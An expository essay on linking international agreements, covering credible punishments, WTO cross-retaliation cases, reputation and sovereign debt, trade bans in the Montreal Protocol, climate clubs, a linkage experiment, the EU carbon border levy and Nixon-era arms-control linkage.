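Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, tell a story about oil producers who agree to limit output and to abandon the deal for ever if anyone overproduces. One state breaks the limit because its leader needs money to put down a rebellion, and the others carry out the threat by producing freely. Later, the leader tells them that the price war has already cost her state more than it gained by overproducing, and that continuing it hurts everyone. It is in the others' interest to agree. But if all the producers can foresee this conversation when they make the deal, the threat to punish for ever is not believable.

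A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to call it off early. According to Downs and Jones, this means in practice that a punishment cannot be so large that both sides would ever want to reduce it.

In the lake example, a government gains 1 by cheating on trade alone and 4 by cheating on both agreements. With δ at 1/2, its later loss depends on how long the governments punish before they return to full cooperation, so forgiving early weakens the linked threat.

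| Periods of punishment | Later loss, trade alone | Later loss, both agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 4.38 |
| For ever | 3.00 | 5.00 |

On its own, the trade agreement holds even if the governments resume cooperation after one period of punishment. The linked agreements need three periods of punishment, because linking uses most of the trade agreement's spare enforcement power to support the pollution agreement.

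Trade cooperation also holds without any link, so after a pollution breach the governments can drop the pollution agreement, keep low tariffs and get 3 a period instead of nothing. If the neighbour expects them to do this at once, it compares a gain of 3 from cheating on pollution with a later loss of 2, as it would with separate agreements.

Theorists have looked for punishments that the injured side would not want to cut short. Suppose the offender must spend one period keeping its tariffs low and its filters running while the injured country does neither. The injured country gets 4 + 5 = 9 in that period instead of its usual 5, so it has no reason to forgive early. The offender gets −1 − 2 = −3 and then returns to 5 a period. It accepts because accepting is worth −3 + 5 = 2, while refusing and taking the same punishment a period later is worth 1.

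A government that cheats on both agreements therefore gets 9 now and a future worth 2 from the next period, which is worth 1 today. The total of 10 equals what it gets by complying forever, so a one-period penance only just deters cheating. Ending both agreements forever would make cheating worth 1 less than complying. Adding a second period of penance, in which the offender gives way on trade alone, would have the same effect.

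Limão assumes that governments carry out the harsh threat and addresses this problem in a footnote. He expects that requiring punishments to be renegotiation-proof would typically lower cooperation with or without linkage, because the credible punishments are milder. If cooperation falls by a similar amount in both cases, his comparison still holds. He doesn't prove that it does, and in the lake example early forgiveness hurts the linked pair of agreements more than the trade agreement alone. Other numbers could reverse this, but when linkage is barely enough to sustain cooperation, governments can't forgive much before cooperation fails.

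Governments may also choose weak penalties because the burden of complying rises and falls. Downs and Jones prefer this explanation for why they find few if any cases in which a state answered a violation by abandoning a treaty and refusing any similar one. A government facing high unemployment may badly want a temporary tariff, and every government knows that it may be in that position one day. All of them may then prefer a treaty that allows an occasional breach with a moderate penalty. Such governments would hardly want to lose their pollution treaty over a temporary tariff.

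### Why a small country would suspend patents instead of raising tariffs

After a WTO ruling, the injured country may withdraw trade concessions, and the offender has no right to respond with new barriers. The threat to withdraw concessions is believable if the injured country gains by doing so, or at least loses little. A small importer that raises tariffs mostly makes its own imports more expensive and barely affects the exporters it is trying to hurt.

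Regional markets can be an exception. Limão points out that Mexico brought a WTO case over Guatemala's anti-dumping duties on Mexican cement, which it probably would not have done unless the duties hurt its producers. Cement is expensive to transport, so neighbouring countries depend on each other's markets. A banana exporter in a dispute with the European Union does not have this kind of leverage.

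A small country can also threaten to stop protecting foreign patents or copyrights, which would make medicines or music cheaper at home while the foreign owners lose royalties. WTO rules allow a government to retaliate under a different agreement only if retaliating under the breached one would be impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough.

Ecuador was the first country the WTO allowed to retaliate in a different area from the one in dispute. In March 2000, arbitrators in its banana dispute with the EU allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $201.6 million a year. They accepted that tariffs on machinery and raw materials would hurt Ecuador's own economy. If retaliation against consumer goods fell short of the total, Ecuador could make up the difference by suspending obligations on wholesale services, sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical indications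 (protected place names such as Champagne). The arbitrators also advised Ecuador to limit copying to its home market, since other countries still had to protect the same rights.

Ecuador never used its permission to retaliate. In April 2001 it reached an understanding with the EU on a new import system. It isn't clear how much Ecuador's threat contributed, because the United States had been imposing duties on European goods over the same banana rules since 1999 and had made its own deal with the EU earlier that month. The banana dispute continued until a wider agreement in 2009.

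Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling supplied from abroad and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, all of which it could take by suspending its intellectual property obligations to the United States. WTO members authorised this in January 2013, and Antigua discussed a website that would sell American films and music without paying their owners. American officials warned that this would damage the prospects for a settlement and discourage foreign investment in the islands. Antigua did not go ahead, and in 2018 it was still complaining at the WTO that the United States had neither complied nor compensated it.

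Brazil won payments from the United States with a threat it never carried out. In 2009 arbitrators authorised it to retaliate over American cotton subsidies, under a formula that gave about $829 million for the following year. Brazil could retaliate in intellectual property and services only for the amount above a threshold. It published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs and began preparing measures against patents and copyrights. Days before the tariffs were due to start in April 2010, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the two governments worked towards a permanent settlement. They ended the case in 2014 with a final American payment of $300 million.

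For several years, the United States paid Brazilian farmers so that it could keep subsidising its own. Brazil's threat won compensation but did not immediately bring the United States into compliance. Brazil threatened to retaliate through both tariffs and intellectual property, so we can't tell from this case what the intellectual property threat achieved by itself.

A threat that works never needs to be carried out, so these threats may have been believable even though none of the three countries used its permission to suspend intellectual property rights. Antigua's case gives more reason for doubt, because the United States kept its restrictions and Antigua still held back. Copying films does little harm to a small country's trade, but Antigua risked losing investors' trust. Its authorised amount was also about one-fortieth of Brazil's, a loss the American government could accept more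 easily than a change in its gambling laws.

### Reputation as a link that nobody has to enforce

The United States warned Antigua of a penalty that no government would have to impose. Investors who see a country break its promises may stay away to protect themselves. Reputation links issues informally if a breach in one area makes others less willing to deal with the offender elsewhere. This avoids the problem of punishers who would rather forgive.

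Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, use this idea to explain why governments repay foreign loans. The usual explanation was that a government that defaulted could not borrow again. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff challenged this in 1989, arguing that a government able to save abroad at the market rate could keep the money it owed, deposit it in a foreign bank and pay for future projects from its savings. Losing access to loans would then do it very little harm.

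Cole and Kehoe's model has ordinary governments, which repay only when it is in their interest, and honest ones, which strongly dislike breaking any contract. Bankers and workers cannot tell the two types apart. If a government breaks one contract, everyone learns that it isn't honest, so bankers stop lending to it and workers stop working for it.

Adding a second loan from another group of bankers doesn't help, for the same reason that linking identical agreements doesn't. To help, the second relationship has to give the government a yearly benefit that savings cannot replace.

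Suppose a worker produces 2 a year for a wage of 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The government can cheat the worker this year by keeping the wage. If it pays now and cheats next year instead, it gives up 0.8 today and gets another 2 a year later, worth 1.8 today, for a gain of 1. Waiting two years gains 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the government also owes 1.11 on a loan and would lose the worker's trust by defaulting, it does better to repay as long as it can put off cheating the worker for at least two years. This holds even when almost nobody thinks the government is the honest type, provided the relationship lasts long enough.

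Cole and Kehoe use Peru to illustrate a government's general reputation. Alan García became president in 1985, limited foreign debt payments to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, which they interpret as a result of damage to his reputation for respecting property in general. But investors didn't need to infer anything from the debt policy, because García had broken contracts with investors at the same time.

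Downs and Jones doubt that states have one general reputation, because a state is more reliable in some treaties than in others. They argue that when a state breaks an agreement, other governments learn something only about its reliability in agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that it values no more than the broken one. If a country misses loan repayments in a recession, for example, other governments may learn little about how it will treat prisoners. The debt model differs mainly in treating a breach as evidence that the government is dishonest, whereas Downs and Jones take it as a sign that one promise had become costly to keep.

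According to Downs and Jones, a country that abandons an agreement it values highly will probably abandon lesser ones too, but breaching a minor treaty is weak evidence that it will breach a major one. On the lake, trade is worth 3 a period and pollution is worth 2, so a government that switches off its filters has not shown that it will break the trade agreement. Formal linkage uses the more valuable agreement to enforce the weaker one, but if Downs and Jones are right, reputation doesn't do this.

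A linkage penalty differs from a loss of reputation in where governments reduce cooperation. A government that doubts another state's reliability reduces cooperation where that state's next breach would hurt it most, while a government trying to coerce the state reduces cooperation where the loss would hurt the state most. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO because of China's human rights record, not because it expected China to cheat on tariffs. It made no matching threat over environmental or arms agreements, and most other governments made no threat at all. This suggests that cross-issue punishment is deliberate and selective, and so depends on whether some government is willing to accept the losses it brings.

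Reputation can still link a treaty to a government's credibility at home. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and Domestic Policy Credibility* (Conconi and Perroni, 2003), firms invest in cleaner equipment because they expect a tax on emissions. Once they have paid for it, the government is tempted to cut the tax because it falls harder on some groups than others. A cut would also let more pollution cross the border, so it would break the government's promises to both the firms and the neighbouring country. The need to keep the firms' trust can therefore help the government keep its agreement abroad, and the agreement can help it keep its promise at home. The threat that firms will stop investing is believable because a lower tax would make the equipment unprofitable. But the link between the two promises works only where the same policy decision breaks both.

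### Trade after a country stops paying its debts

Researchers can test cross-issue punishment on the many cases of sovereign default, in which a government fails to pay its debts. If creditor countries punish defaulters through trade, trade between them should fall after a default.

Rose (2002), in *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts*, looked for such a fall in fifty years of data on more than 200 trading partners. He used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. After a debt renegotiation, trade was about 8% a year lower than predicted, and the effect lasted for around fifteen years. The fall may not be a deliberate penalty, however. Rose suggests that creditors may want to deter other debtors, or that the short-term credit that pays for shipments may become harder to get.

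If creditors punished a defaulter by cutting trade, its trade with them should fall more than its trade with other countries. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, found that it did not. They also found little evidence of punishment by a wider group of major creditors. The defaulter's trade falls even with countries that lost nothing in the default, which fits scarce credit or a general loss of trust better than a linked threat.

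The fall in trade may also come partly from whatever caused the default. Sandleris (2016) surveys theories in which governments default because it is their best option, despite the costs in output and welfare. Such a country is often already short of the foreign currency it needs for imports, though Rose tries to control for some of these problems. Direct investment fits the idea of punishment a little better, since after a default it seems to fall mainly from creditor countries, but those investors may also be protecting themselves.

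Studies of actual defaults also miss any threats that worked, because a government that repaid for fear of losing trade never defaulted. Rose's cases are also renegotiations, in which creditors had agreed to new terms and so had less reason to punish. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that creditors don't routinely carry out trade threats, but it is weak evidence against the idea that such threats sometimes prevent default.

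### The promise to stop

A country that has broken an agreement will comply again only if it expects the punishment to end once it does. If its exports will face high tariffs anyway, it may as well leave its pollution filters off. A linked threat therefore has to come with a believable promise to lift the punishment, and a country may doubt the promise even if it believes the threat. Governments under sanctions over weapons programmes have had reason to doubt such promises when the other side delayed or withdrew sanctions relief.

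Part of the difficulty is that the firms protected by a retaliatory tariff want to keep it. In the early 1960s, European governments raised barriers to American chicken, and the United States answered with tariffs on several goods, including a 25% tariff on light trucks. It later dropped several of the others, but the truck tariff, which American truck makers had good reason to defend, was still in force sixty years later.

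Two governments that both want to end a trade war still have to agree on the terms. Fearon argues that ending one resembles bargaining over a new agreement, with each side holding out for the better deal. Suppose renewed trade is worth 1 a year in total, each country's preferred terms give it 0.6 and the other country 0.4, and the trade war costs each country 0.5 a year. If both discount the future at 5% a year and don't settle at once, his formula gives an average delay of 2.2 years. If they discount it at 2.5%, the average delay doubles to 4.4 years.

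The model assumes only two possible deals, so its figures aren't forecasts. But they weaken the argument that governments will always forgive too quickly for threats to be believable. Patient governments, which are most able to keep a linked agreement, may also take the longest to restore it after a breach.

The two sides may also disagree about whether the offender has complied. In 1999, with the WTO's permission, the United States and Canada raised duties on European goods because the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 2003 the EU adopted a revised ban, said new scientific work justified it and asked for the duties to end, but the United States and Canada kept them. The EU brought a case, and in 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle whether the revised ban complied and told the parties to begin another proceeding. In 2009 the United States agreed to lower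 its duties in exchange for a larger EU quota for hormone-free beef. A treaty that appoints someone to find breaches also needs to appoint someone to decide, by a deadline, whether a breach has ended.

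## Trade measures as enforcement for environmental agreements

A government that stays out of its neighbours' treaty to cut pollution still gets cleaner air from their cuts, and it breaches no agreement by making none of its own. Barrett and Dannenberg cite earlier work by Barrett in which persuading countries to join a treaty is harder than making members comply. The usual remedy is participation linkage through trade, in which members tax or refuse goods from countries that stay out.

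### Why trade is easier to enforce than clean air

Trade among many countries is a set of two-party bargains, so if one country raises tariffs on another, the injured country can raise tariffs on that country alone while trade between the other pairs carries on. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the steel tariffs the United States imposed in 2002. After the WTO ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003.

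Countries can't punish a single country by polluting more, because the extra pollution also harms those that kept to the agreement. Suppose each of five countries can cut its emissions. Every cut is worth 2 to each of the five, including the one that makes it, and a country that doesn't cut saves 5. If all five cut, each gets 10. If one stops, it gets 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, and the others fall to 8. If a second country stops in retaliation, the first still gets 11. The first falls below its original 10, to 9, only after two others have stopped. By then the two countries that are still cutting get 4 each.

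The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, shows the difficulty of enforcing a treaty without an outside penalty. Its members agreed in 2001 that a country exceeding its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so the country could demand a generous limit, or accept a strict one and miss it again. The other members could also bar the offender from trading emission permits. Barrett doubts they would, because barring a large seller would raise the price for every buyer, and barring a large buyer would lower it for every seller.

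### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

Supporters of trade measures usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. The original Article 4, published on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, required members to stop importing the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, it also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting the substances to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the substances, and those that did not object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-members.

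The trade ban changes how each new member affects a country that makes refrigerators with CFCs and is deciding whether to join the Montreal Protocol. Without the ban, each new member makes staying out more attractive, because factories in member countries close and the outsider can take over their customers. With the ban, each new member is one more market the outsider can't sell to and one more supplier it can't buy from. Once membership passes a tipping point, the remaining countries lose more by staying out than by giving up CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this happening in the refrigerant market, which shrank for non-members as others signed.

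Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, showed in a formal model that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. Such a clause binds no country until enough have joined, so no government has to go first. If the clause works, every country joins and none faces sanctions. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the substances it controlled.

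The threat was also believable, unlike many linked threats. A member that kept trading with non-members would have seen its CFC production move abroad, which economists call leakage. Banning the trade therefore protected the member's own industry as well as the treaty. Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never needed to impose the restrictions. Governments had also planned to ban goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea when experts judged it unworkable.

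Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tested for the tipping effect using countries' ratification dates. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the benefit of joining grows over time. He estimates whether one country's membership speeds up or delays the others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. Dates alone can't easily separate this effect from the effect of news that reached every government at once, such as new measurements of the ozone hole, so the result depends on the model being roughly right. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, apply a similar method to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their simulations, mechanisms that make joining more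 valuable as membership grows can bring full membership sooner.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was one of several incentives to join and comply. From 1990 the treaty also paid developing countries for the cost of complying, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first resisted joining, became a member in 1992, after the fund was set up. Substitutes were fairly cheap, CFC producers were well placed to make them, and the damage from ozone loss was large. The case shows that a trade ban can work alongside payments and cheap substitutes, but not how much the ban would have achieved alone.

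The Kigali Amendment of 2016, the newest part of the Montreal Protocol, raises the same question. It covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs and warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer. According to UNEP, 160 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by late October 2024. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Haiti joins global effort against climate change* (2026) put the number at 173 in April 2026. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members starts only in 2033, so these governments joined years before it applied. They may have been anticipating the ban, or they may have found the amendment cheap to comply with, since UNEP notes that substitutes already existed for many uses.

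Trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol don't always get every country to join. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) lists two other treaties that restrict trade with outsiders, the convention on endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, which lets members trade waste with an outsider under a separate agreement, so the penalty for staying out is weaker than it was under the Montreal Protocol.

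### A climate club

Producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, so a trade ban on the goods responsible would have to cover nearly all trade. William Nordhaus's climate club would use a tariff instead. Each member would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions, and all members would put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He chose a uniform tariff because it is simple to run and because its purpose is to make staying out expensive, so it doesn't need to reflect the carbon emitted in making each product.

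In a 2015 article, William Nordhaus simulated climate clubs among 15 regions under four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club did much more than countries would do by themselves. At target prices up to about $50, fairly low tariffs produced high membership. At $100, even the highest tariff he tried didn't bring in every region. The simulations had three kinds of outcome: every region joined and no tariff was paid, some regions joined and trade with the rest suffered, or no club formed and trade went on as before.

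A high carbon price is much harder to enforce than a low one. If each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before, doubling the price roughly quadruples the cost of joining the club. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a $25 price costs a country 0.05% of its income a year, after counting its own benefit from a better climate. A $50 price would cost 0.2% and a $100 price 0.8%. If each percentage point of tariff costs an outsider 0.1% of income, the tariff needed to make joining worthwhile rises from 0.5% to 2% and then to 8%. This assumes that all the country's customers are in the club. If only half are, the tariff has to be twice as high.

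Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because all countries would have agreed beforehand to change trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would not be believed. Governments keep tariffs low mainly because they expect other countries to retaliate if they raise them, so a government whose exports had just been taxed would want to respond.

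A simulation study summarised by Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance, found that large coalitions cut emissions considerably, but that retaliatory tariffs could cancel the gain by making the world poorer. Coalitions were unlikely to last without the United States and Europe, whose large imports make a tariff effective. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. An embargo on free riders stabilised the agreement for some parameter values and was unnecessary, useless or harmful for others.

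### What retaliation does to the tipping point

The effect of retaliation is easy to calculate in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, which has N identical countries. A government deciding whether to join expects k others to be members. Its net gain from not cutting emissions, g, is what it saves minus the climate benefit it gives up, which is 5 − 2 = 3 in the five-country example. The government loses w per trading partner if a mutual trade war replaces free trade.

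If the government joins, it trades freely with the k members and has a trade war with the N − 1 − k outsiders. If it stays out, it trades freely with the outsiders and has a trade war with the members. Joining therefore changes its trade payoff by w times the difference between the two groups, and it costs g. Joining pays if

w × [k − (N − 1 − k)] > g, which is the same as k > (N − 1)/2 + g/(2w).

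The right side is the tipping point. With N = 5, g = 3 and w = 3, the tipping point is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so three other members are enough. If trade is worth less, with w = 1, it rises to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and all four others must be members. If w is below 0.75, no number of members is enough, because even a trade war with all four partners costs less than cutting emissions.

With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that gives each of the others a 50% chance of joining will therefore stay out, even when all countries would gain from joining together.

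Without retaliation, the club is much easier to start. Suppose a member that taxes an outsider gains 0.5 more than it would from free trade if the outsider doesn't respond, and the outsider gets −1 from that trade. Then one other member is enough to make joining worthwhile, for both values of w. Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders don't retaliate thus accounts for much of the difference between a club that grows from two countries and one that needs nearly all of them at the start.

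The formula also suggests that a club has less leverage when tariffs are already high for other reasons, because an outsider has less free trade to lose, which makes w smaller. Barrett and Dannenberg argued in 2019, when average tariffs were low, that raising tariffs gave more leverage than offering further cuts. American tariffs have risen a great deal since, so a club that included the United States would now have less to withdraw.

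### Testing the link with five players

Barrett and Dannenberg used these numbers in an experiment with 600 students at two German universities. Groups of five played 25 rounds, and in each round a student handed in a red card (cut emissions) or a black one (don't). The instructions never mentioned trade or climate. In the unlinked game, card choices never disrupted trade, and the black card always paid 3 more than the red. In the linked game, players who chose different cards were in a trade war with each other, and the payoffs were as follows.

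| Red cards among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trade gains, play red | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High trade gains, play black | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low trade gains, play red | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low trade gains, play black | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

With high trade gains, each player gets 22 in the best outcome and 17 if nobody cooperates. But a link that only some players honour is worse than no link. For example, if two play red and three play black, the two get 7 and the three get 15.

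Every group played the unlinked game for five rounds, then voted on which game to play for the next five. Each group voted four times in all. In the unilateral version, one vote was enough to impose the link on everybody, and each player could still choose either card. In the multilateral version, the link needed as many votes as the tipping point, which was three with high trade gains and four with low ones. If it passed, those who had voted for it had to play red for all five rounds. This rule mimics a treaty that binds its signatories once enough of them have signed. Each version had 20 groups at each level of trade gains.

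When one player could impose the link and trade gains were high, 19 groups tried linking, of which 15 coordinated very well and four failed. When trade gains were low, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half coordinated. The table below shows how often groups linked and how the linked groups did in the last five rounds.

| Trade gains and rule | Linked after first vote | Linked after last vote | Red cards played in linked groups, last phase | Average payoff in linked groups, last phase |
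|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, one player can impose the link | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 |
| High, majority binds itself | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 |
| Low, one player can impose the link | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 |
| Low, majority binds itself | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 |

Groups that needed a majority to impose the link were slower to try it but almost always succeeded when they did. With low trade gains, they earned more on average than groups in which one player could impose it. With high trade gains, average earnings were similar under the two rules because the high earnings of groups that linked early offset the low earnings of groups that failed. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the majority rule at both levels of trade gains.

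Groups rarely recovered from a failed unilateral link. In 15 of 18 such cases, the group either kept linking and failing or gave up on linking. A group that had put off linking under the majority rule could still adopt it later without having damaged anything.

Students risked little by voting for the link, since they owed nothing if it failed to win a majority. Yet many voted against it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that these students expected the others to behave the same way in both games. A player who thinks the others choose their cards by coin toss would expect to do better in the unlinked game. Students who never played the linked game reported roughly this belief in a questionnaire afterwards, though their experience in the experiment may have shaped their answers.

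A third version kept the majority vote but left those who voted for the link free to play black, and it did no better than letting one player impose the link. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A non-binding recommendation of tariffs by climate negotiators would resemble this third version.

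The experiment favored linkage by making all five players identical and equally able to hurt each other, but worked against it by not letting them talk. It also assumed that trade would stay free without a link, so its results can't be used to estimate how likely a real trade war is. Barrett and Dannenberg leave open whether the gains from trade are large enough, relative to the cost of cutting emissions, for a climate link to have a tipping point.

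### When making one agreement a condition of another backfires

A treaty can go further than a tariff by admitting countries to free trade only if they also sign the environmental agreement. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, compares this rule, called conditionality, with two others. Under separation, countries can't use trade to penalise those that stay out of the environmental agreement. Under open rules, they can combine the agreements as they like. She builds on her model with Carlo Perroni, in which agreements are binding once signed, so the only question is who joins.

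Conditionality helps most when the environmental stakes are small relative to the gains from trade. It can hinder cooperation when complying is expensive, apparently because it limits how the remaining members can respond to a country that leaves.

Suppose three countries can each clean up at a cost of 10, and each clean-up is worth 4 to every country. Trade is worth 6 to each country if all three trade freely. If only two form a bloc, trade is worth 5 to each member and 1 to the third country. With no trade agreement, it is worth 2 to each. If all three countries cooperate on both issues, each gets 12 − 10 + 6 = 8.

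Under open rules, a country that refuses to clean up is worse off. The other two would each get 8 in benefits from cleaning up at a cost of 10, so they stop as well, and the country that refused gets only its 6 from trade, compared with 8 if it had stayed in. Under conditionality, if a country stays out of both agreements, the other two each get 8 − 10 + 5 = 3 from keeping both and 2 from dropping both, so they keep both. The outsider then gets 8 from their clean-up and 1 from trade, a total of 9, which is more than the 8 it would get inside. Conditionality is meant to punish free riding, but here it makes free riding profitable because the members can't stop cleaning up without losing their trade bloc.

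If every trade figure doubles, full cooperation is worth 14 and staying out is worth 10, so the condition works again. Separating the issues also has mixed effects in Conconi's analysis. It removes a punishment, but it can make partial deals harder to sustain, which sometimes makes the full deal more attractive. She concludes that no single rule suits every pair of issues. Linkage suits the Montreal Protocol, where giving up CFCs was cheap, better than it suits a climate agreement with a high carbon price. Even where a link holds, it may do so by giving up some free trade for stricter standards, as Limão's model predicts.

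### Europe's carbon border levy

Barrett distinguishes two purposes for trade measures in a climate agreement. One is to force countries to join, as Nordhaus's tariff would. The other is to stop leakage, by charging importers the carbon price that domestic producers already pay. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to stop leakage. It covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

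The EU began charging its carbon border levy on 1 January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. Importers will buy certificates for their 2026 imports from February 2027, at a price based on the cost of EU emission permits, and must hand them over by the end of September 2027. In October 2025 the EU exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. The European Commission estimated that this would exempt about 90% of importers while covering about 99% of the emissions. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the levy to about 180 products made largely of steel and aluminium.

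The charge starts small because European producers still receive most of their permits free, and the EU is phasing these out by 2034. Suppose a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions, the EU benchmark for free permits is 1.5 tonnes, and a permit for one tonne of emissions costs €80. In 2026 a European producer gets free permits for 97.5% of the benchmark, or about 1.46 tonnes, so the importer pays for the remaining 0.54 tonnes, about €43. In 2034 the importer pays for both tonnes, €160. If the country of origin has already charged the steelmaker €30 per tonne of emissions, the importer deducts €60 and pays €100.

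This deduction gives other governments an incentive to tax carbon themselves, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the incentive applies only to goods sold in Europe. If a country sells 5% of its steel there, the levy doesn't cover the other 95%. Exporters can also send Europe the output of their cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting emissions.

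Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour compared the two kinds of measure in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (*Econometrica*, 2025). They used a model of world trade with many countries and industries to calculate the most that each policy could achieve. Even when set optimally, carbon border taxes did little to reduce global emissions. A climate club that used tariffs to penalize countries for staying out could reduce them substantially. This result depends on outsiders joining in response to the tariffs, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players often failed to do.

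Other governments have responded to the levy in different ways:

- Russia opened a WTO dispute against it in May 2025.
- India, which regards it as a trade barrier, concluded a trade agreement with the EU in January 2026 without winning an exemption.
- The United States obtained a promise in August 2025 that the EU would work on more flexible rules for American firms.
- Britain plans a similar levy of its own from January 2027 and agreed in May 2025 to work towards joining its permit market to the EU's, which would exempt its goods.
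- China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had been planning to do so for years.

These responses include some new carbon pricing, bargaining and one lawsuit, but so far nothing like the trade war in the linked game. The levy is probably too small and too closely tied to what European firms pay to provoke one.

The EU's carbon border levy doesn't enforce a climate agreement, because it charges for the carbon in a product, whatever the government of the producing country has promised or done. None of the climate treaties has a trade penalty, although an early draft of the 2015 Paris Agreement included options to allow one and to leave the subject out. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, the levy on a tonne of American steel stayed the same. The EU could turn the levy into enforcement by charging more for goods from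 countries that leave or miss their targets. It would then need to answer the questions Barrett raises about coercive tariffs, such as who decides what each country owes, and a steelmaker could no longer avoid the charge just by cutting its own plant's emissions.

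## Arms control tied to trade, aid and technology

Unlike the climate treaties, several arms agreements have depended on trade, fuel or sanctions. These links matter more when one side has far more weapons than the other. The United States and the Soviet Union could each answer a breach of a missile treaty by building more missiles, so neither needed to link the treaty to another area. That threat meant little to North Korea or Iran, since the United States already had thousands of warheads. Instead, the United States offered them benefits such as reactors or access to oil markets, which it could withdraw after a breach.

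### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet leaders wanted talks on strategic weapons, meaning long-range nuclear missiles and the defences against them. Nixon wanted Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East. In a letter of 4 February to his secretaries of state and defense, he explained how he meant to use the talks to get that help. The letter is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. The previous administration had tried to keep agreements with Moscow separate from disputes elsewhere. Nixon thought this might suit scientific exchanges, but he feared that the Soviets would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while they made trouble in other places. He therefore wanted the timing of the talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam,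 and he kept open the option of holding no talks.

His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said that ten years of separate arms negotiations had produced some successes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that weapons and tension had both increased. He could hardly think of an incident in the previous twenty years in which the balance of arms had brought war closer, but political quarrels had often done so.

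Nixon was much less definite with the Soviets. On 17 February he told their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that agreement on one issue didn't have to wait until others were settled, though progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. Malcolm Toon, a State Department official at the meeting, thought the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Kissinger was pleased with the Soviets' interest in talks and wrote to Nixon that "we have the 'linkage.' Our problem is how to play it."

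This was leverage more than enforcement, because the Soviet Union had promised nothing about Vietnam. It also could not work out what it would lose by sending a given shipment of weapons to Hanoi. The vagueness let Nixon decide case by case, but it gave the Soviets little reason to change any particular policy.

The talks opened in November 1969. In 1970, before the negotiators had agreed on any limits, the United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Waiting for the right political moment to start the talks may have meant missing a chance to limit these missiles.

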